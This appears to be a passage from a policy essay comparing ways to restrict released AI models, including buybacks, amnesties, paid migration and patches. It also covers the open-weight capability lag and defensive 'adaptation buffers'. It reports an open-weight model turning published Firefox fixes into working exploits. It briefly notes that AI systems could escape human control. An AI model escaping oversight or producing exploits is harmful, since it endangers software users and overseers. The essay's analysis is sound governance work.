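Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. Organisations that keep careful inventories probably also protect their servers, so the scan would find fewer of them than of the others, and the estimate would be too high. An error in the other direction comes from copies that could not appear on either list, such as one on a private laptop with no internet connection, because the formula leaves them out.

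## Phase-outs, buybacks, patches and monitoring compared for AI

A regulator can choose among these measures without an exact count of copies, because a few properties of a product largely determine what each measure can achieve. The table compares the cases on five of these properties.

| Case | Can holders copy it? | Does it wear out? | Are holders known? | Is there a chokepoint? | Is a substitute available? |
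|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old US power plants | No | Slowly | Yes | The owners themselves | Yes, but the law made it dearer |
| Stored CFCs and halons | No | It leaks away | Only some | Factories, for new supply only | Mostly, though not yet for some aircraft |
| Banned guns | No | Very slowly | Only where police kept records | Dealers and importers, for new supply only | Often a legal gun |
| Faulty copies of Log4j | Yes | No | Often not, and many did not know they had it | The main download site and software suppliers | Yes, the corrected version |
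| Hiring software exempt under the EU AI Act | Usually only the provider can | No | Yes, to the provider | The provider | Yes |
| GPT-4o and Claude | Only the owner can | No | Yes | The owner | Yes, with preparation |
| DeepSeek in US agencies | Yes | No | Agencies are, but not every product that contains it | Federal purchasing | Yes |
| Kimi K3 at commercial hosts | Yes | No | Yes | The hosts | Yes, though some are weaker |
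| Image generators on home computers | Yes | No | No | Download sites, for new copies only | Yes, for lawful uses |

Copying matters most for removal, because one surviving copy can replace all the deleted ones. Known holders and chokepoints affect how far a rule can reduce use, and the availability of a good substitute affects how willingly people comply.

Favourable answers do not guarantee a good result. US officials knew who owned every old power plant, and nobody could copy one, yet many plants kept running for decades because Congress had made replacements more expensive and set no end date. Legislators could make the same mistake with hosted AI models, which are the easiest to control.

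### What each measure can do

Some copies of open-weight models run at companies that sell access to them, and others run on their holders' own machines.

| Measure | Models hosted by their owner | Open weights at commercial hosts | Private copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Hard to justify for long | Keeps old models in use if it has no end date | Avoids a law that nobody can enforce |
| Transition period | Works well | Works well if customers can switch | Works for most companies, but individuals may never hear of it |
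| Removal order | Fast and complete if nobody has stolen the weights | Fast, but some customers download the model or go abroad | Works only in organisations that officials can inspect |
| Buyback | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Fails |
| Patch | Reaches every user within days | Reaches every customer of a host that installs it | Reaches willing holders |
| Monitoring | The owner can see all use | Hosts can report totals | Finds an unknown share |

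A new rule can probably achieve most by targeting commercial hosts. The model they run may be impossible to recall, but the hosts are businesses that a regulator can find and fine. A regulator could order them to install a filter immediately and stop offering the model a few months later, which would give customers time to test a replacement.

How well restrictions work on private copies depends mainly on who holds them. A transition period or removal order can work for a company that answers official letters, but for an anonymous person with a laptop, a ban mainly gives police grounds to charge them if officers happen to find the file.

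### Why paying for a file fails

If the owner of a banned gun values it at 800 and the government offers 1,000, the owner sells and no longer has the gun. Someone who sells an AI model can keep a copy and go on using it, so the offer is as attractive to a holder who values the model at 8,000 as to one who values it at 800. Officials could therefore report that every known holder had accepted while use stayed the same.

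A buyback could increase the number of copies. As long as the model is available somewhere, people who have never used it can download it and sell it to the government. Even a small payment would encourage this, because copying a file costs almost nothing. At 100 per copy, 50,000 such claims would cost 5 million without removing any existing users. The government could limit payment to people who used the model before a certain date, but it would need invoices or hosts' records as proof.

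It could also penalise sellers who keep a copy. Let V be the value of keeping one, p the chance of discovery, F the fine, and P the payment, which a cheating seller has to return. A seller who cares only about money deletes every copy if

p(F + P) > V

With V at 800, P at 1,000 and a 1% chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed 79,000. Without the payment, a ban on possession would need a fine of 80,000 to have the same effect, so the payment adds almost nothing to the incentive to delete. It may still be fair to people who obtained the model lawfully, and it could make a ban easier to pass.

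Inspection helps somewhat with companies. An auditor can check a firm's servers, and a manager who has to confirm deletion under oath, as Everalbum did, risks more by lying than the file is worth. But neither check can rule out a copy on an employee's own disk.

Payment could work before a model's release, when only the developer has the weights. A government might pay the developer not to release them. But if it did so regularly, it would reward developers for building models that alarm officials.

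A government could also buy the chips, which, unlike model weights, nobody can copy. The chips needed to run Kimi K3 cost about $512,000, but they also run harmless models, and anyone who sold them could rent others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* instead proposes building verification into new AI chips and accepting that older ones will run without it for years. It compares this with the Montreal Protocol and argues that regulators need only "govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". That could eventually work for large models, because data centres replace their chips, but it would do little about small models on ordinary computers. The paper also warns that governments could use such controls to suppress research or commercial rivals.

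### What a government could pay for instead

A firm that gives up a model has to test a replacement, adapt its software and retrain its staff. A government can pay for that work and check that the new system is running, which is much easier than checking that the old model has been deleted. Once the replacement works, most firms have little reason to go back to the old model, even if they still have a backup.

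In an invented example, 1,000 firms use a restricted model and officials can identify 900 of them. If 80% of those accept help to switch, 720 firms stop using the model and 280 continue. Officials know who 180 of these are but have never found the other 100. Someone who has the model and wants it for attacks does not apply for help, so the offer does not affect them.

If the help costs 5,000 per firm, the government spends 3.6 million on the 720 firms. Some of them would have moved to a newer model anyway. If a quarter would have, the programme caused only 540 departures, at a cost of about 6,670 each.

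The reduction in harm also depends on how much harm the hostile holder causes. Suppose each firm causes one unit of accidental harm a year. If the hostile holder causes 500 units, the departure of 72% of the firms reduces total harm from 1,500 to 780, or by 48%. If the hostile holder causes 10,000 units, the same departures reduce total harm by less than 7%.

The offer also makes later enforcement easier. The 180 firms that refused help can hardly argue that switching was too expensive, so ordering them to stop would be fairer than if they had had no warning. If they all obeyed, only the 100 unidentified firms would still be using the model. But generous payments may make firms readier to adopt risky models next time, or lead them to delay leaving until an offer arrives. An early cutoff date and a payment that covers only part of the cost would reduce both problems.

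Cheap access to a safer model could attract some of the unidentified firms, because they would not have to admit to anything. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests monitored cloud services with subsidised access, and predicts that these would keep more activity where auditors can see it. Price is one obstacle. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a subsidy would have to cover about 98% of the price of Opus to match DeepSeek. The subsidy would be about 60% for Opus 4.6, which cost $15.17 per task, to match GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, which cost $6.12.

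Many firms run their own models to keep data private or to avoid depending on a host, and a cheap hosted service offers neither benefit. For them, the best substitute would be another open-weight model with better safeguards, such as one trained on filtered data. A government could pay to develop it once and let everyone download it. Few firms would switch unless it were about as good as the restricted model.

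An amnesty costs even less. A firm that declares its use gets immunity for past use and a fixed period to switch, and officials get a list of holders they can warn about faults. Suppose switching costs 5,000 and the fine for undeclared use is 50,000. A firm that considers only cost will declare if it believes the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the government pays 4,000 of the switching cost, that threshold falls to 2%, so an amnesty and paid migration work better together than separately.

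Some managers would declare nothing because they do not know what their staff use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. An amnesty should therefore protect both employees who tell their employer and employers who tell the government. It also needs a legal guarantee that officials will not use the declarations to prosecute, or cautious firms will stay silent.

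### Whether restrictions push use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* contends that restrictions without governed alternatives mostly move risk elsewhere. It argues that staff turn to unofficial tools, countries without their own data centres depend more on foreign clouds, and customers go to providers outside Western rules. Besides the Gartner survey, its evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities broke it up.

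This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many comply. A rule can still halve use if half the people it targets evade it. The evidence also covers only chips and office chatbots, not people who had to give up a model they had already downloaded. The paper acknowledges that restrictions can reduce real risks in some cases. It is more convincing when it argues that regulators can no longer see how people use a model once they move to private copies, because a host can report its customers' use and a private holder usually won't.

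*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that people without access to an AI model eventually find an adequate substitute through theft, distillation or a competitor's release. If a group does so at rate λ, the share that has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). In the baseline, sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders need 1.43. After one year, about 61% of the attackers have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Releasing the model at the start would therefore have increased access more for defenders than for these attackers.

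The times are assumptions, and Commey stresses that the result does not make release the better policy. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. A well-funded attacker has probably kept a copy of any model that is already public, so a ban on hosting would barely delay that attacker. The ban would stop some casual misuse, but it would also cut off a hospital that used a host because it had no chips of its own. A regulator could reduce that harm by letting approved hosts keep serving such customers.

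### Whether old models become harmless

Legislators might leave existing models alone, reasoning that better ones will soon make them irrelevant. This argument depends on how quickly abilities spread and on whether a model becomes less dangerous when others overtake it.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score and compares the best open-weight model each day with earlier leading models. From January to late May 2026, open-weight models were four months behind on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. By this measure, an open model has caught up once the older leading model is no longer clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

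The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, and companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that the gap has fluctuated and may not stay small.

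Home computers are further behind. Epoch AI most recently estimated, in August 2025, that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card holds a compressed model of up to about 40 billion parameters, so Kimi K3 is far too large for it. The practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. If the trend has continued, home computers can match a leading model roughly 6 to 12 months after its release, even if a regulator restricts every host.

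A model keeps its capabilities when newer models overtake it. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when the leading model, GPT-5.5, scored about 158. If the best model reaches 175 in a year, the gap will grow to about 23 points, but Kimi K2.6 will still be able to write the same code and answer the same questions.

Whether those abilities remain dangerous depends on the defences. If a bank keeps improving its fraud detection, an old model may become useless for defrauding it. But the arrival of a better model doesn't make instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen any less effective. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates policies aimed at the most advanced models from those aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Which model is currently best makes little difference to the second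 kind. Toner accepts that defenders can use newer models against attackers with older ones, but only to some extent and in some cases.

A model can also find new targets. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks after the developers published the fixes but before they shipped them to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 will be an old model in 2028, but there will be new fixes for it to exploit.

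Better tools can make an existing model more useful without changing its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Users can use more computing power on each answer, connect the model to other software, or give it specialised data. One new technique for using more computing power let an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters perform as well as much larger reasoning models. Once somebody publishes how to build such a system, others can copy it freely.

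Added computing power and tools improve old models only up to a point. Goemans and colleagues note that extra computing power did little for earlier models, and that complex tool systems can gain more from a highly capable model than from a weak one. Newer models may therefore improve faster, even as old ones become more dangerous. Old models also get cheaper to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the chips needed to run Kimi K3 would cost about $176,000 after three years.

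Obsolescence is therefore a reasonable argument for exempting a model that was harmless to begin with, but a poor one for exempting a dangerous model. Even the harmless model should be retested from time to time as tools improve. The existence of similar models does not make a model harmless either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

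### Time to build defences

If people will eventually have a dangerous AI ability regardless of the law, governments can use the time before then to prepare. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when experts can clearly foresee an ability to when it is widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread as limiting that spread becomes harder.

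In Toner's examples, governments would screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field. She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open releases for a limited time and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

Suppose experts foresee an ability in January, a closed model has it in April, and an open-weight model follows in October. The buffer between the forecast and the open release is nine months. If hospitals need 15 months to replace their vulnerable systems, they are exposed for six months. Forecasting the ability three months earlier and delaying the open release by three months would close the gap.

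Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to use such a period. According to Just Security, it gave an early version of Mythos to 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations to find and fix faults in important software. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos said defenders had "something like six months", which is close to the lag Epoch AI measured for cybersecurity in October.

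Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. In Commey's model, let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the time until public release. The chance that a defender finishes first is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's assumed rate for attackers and a six-month window, a defender has a 52% chance of finishing in time if the work takes six months on average, and a 32% chance if it takes a year.

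People disagree about whether defenders can move fast enough. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks companies should not release dangerous abilities openly. Both may be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model quickly and most hospitals do not. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique may suddenly make existing models much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control.

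Governments may also waste the time that restrictions gain. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan favour stronger defences over restrictions that gain only a few months, but admit that US governments have done little to build them. Defences need money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a restriction affects a few companies and the president can sometimes impose it alone. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models from attackers may divert money and political attention from repairing weak systems. But the two approaches need not compete, since a short delay is worth much more if defenders use it.

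For abilities that existing open-weight models already have, much of the buffer has gone. Better defences can still reduce the harm, and they are the only measure that works against copies nobody can find. Firefox's developers, for example, could deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them, which would give attackers less time to exploit the flaws, whichever model they had kept. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about release decisions, arguing that the same model may pose an acceptable risk to a well-prepared society but an unacceptable one to a less prepared society.
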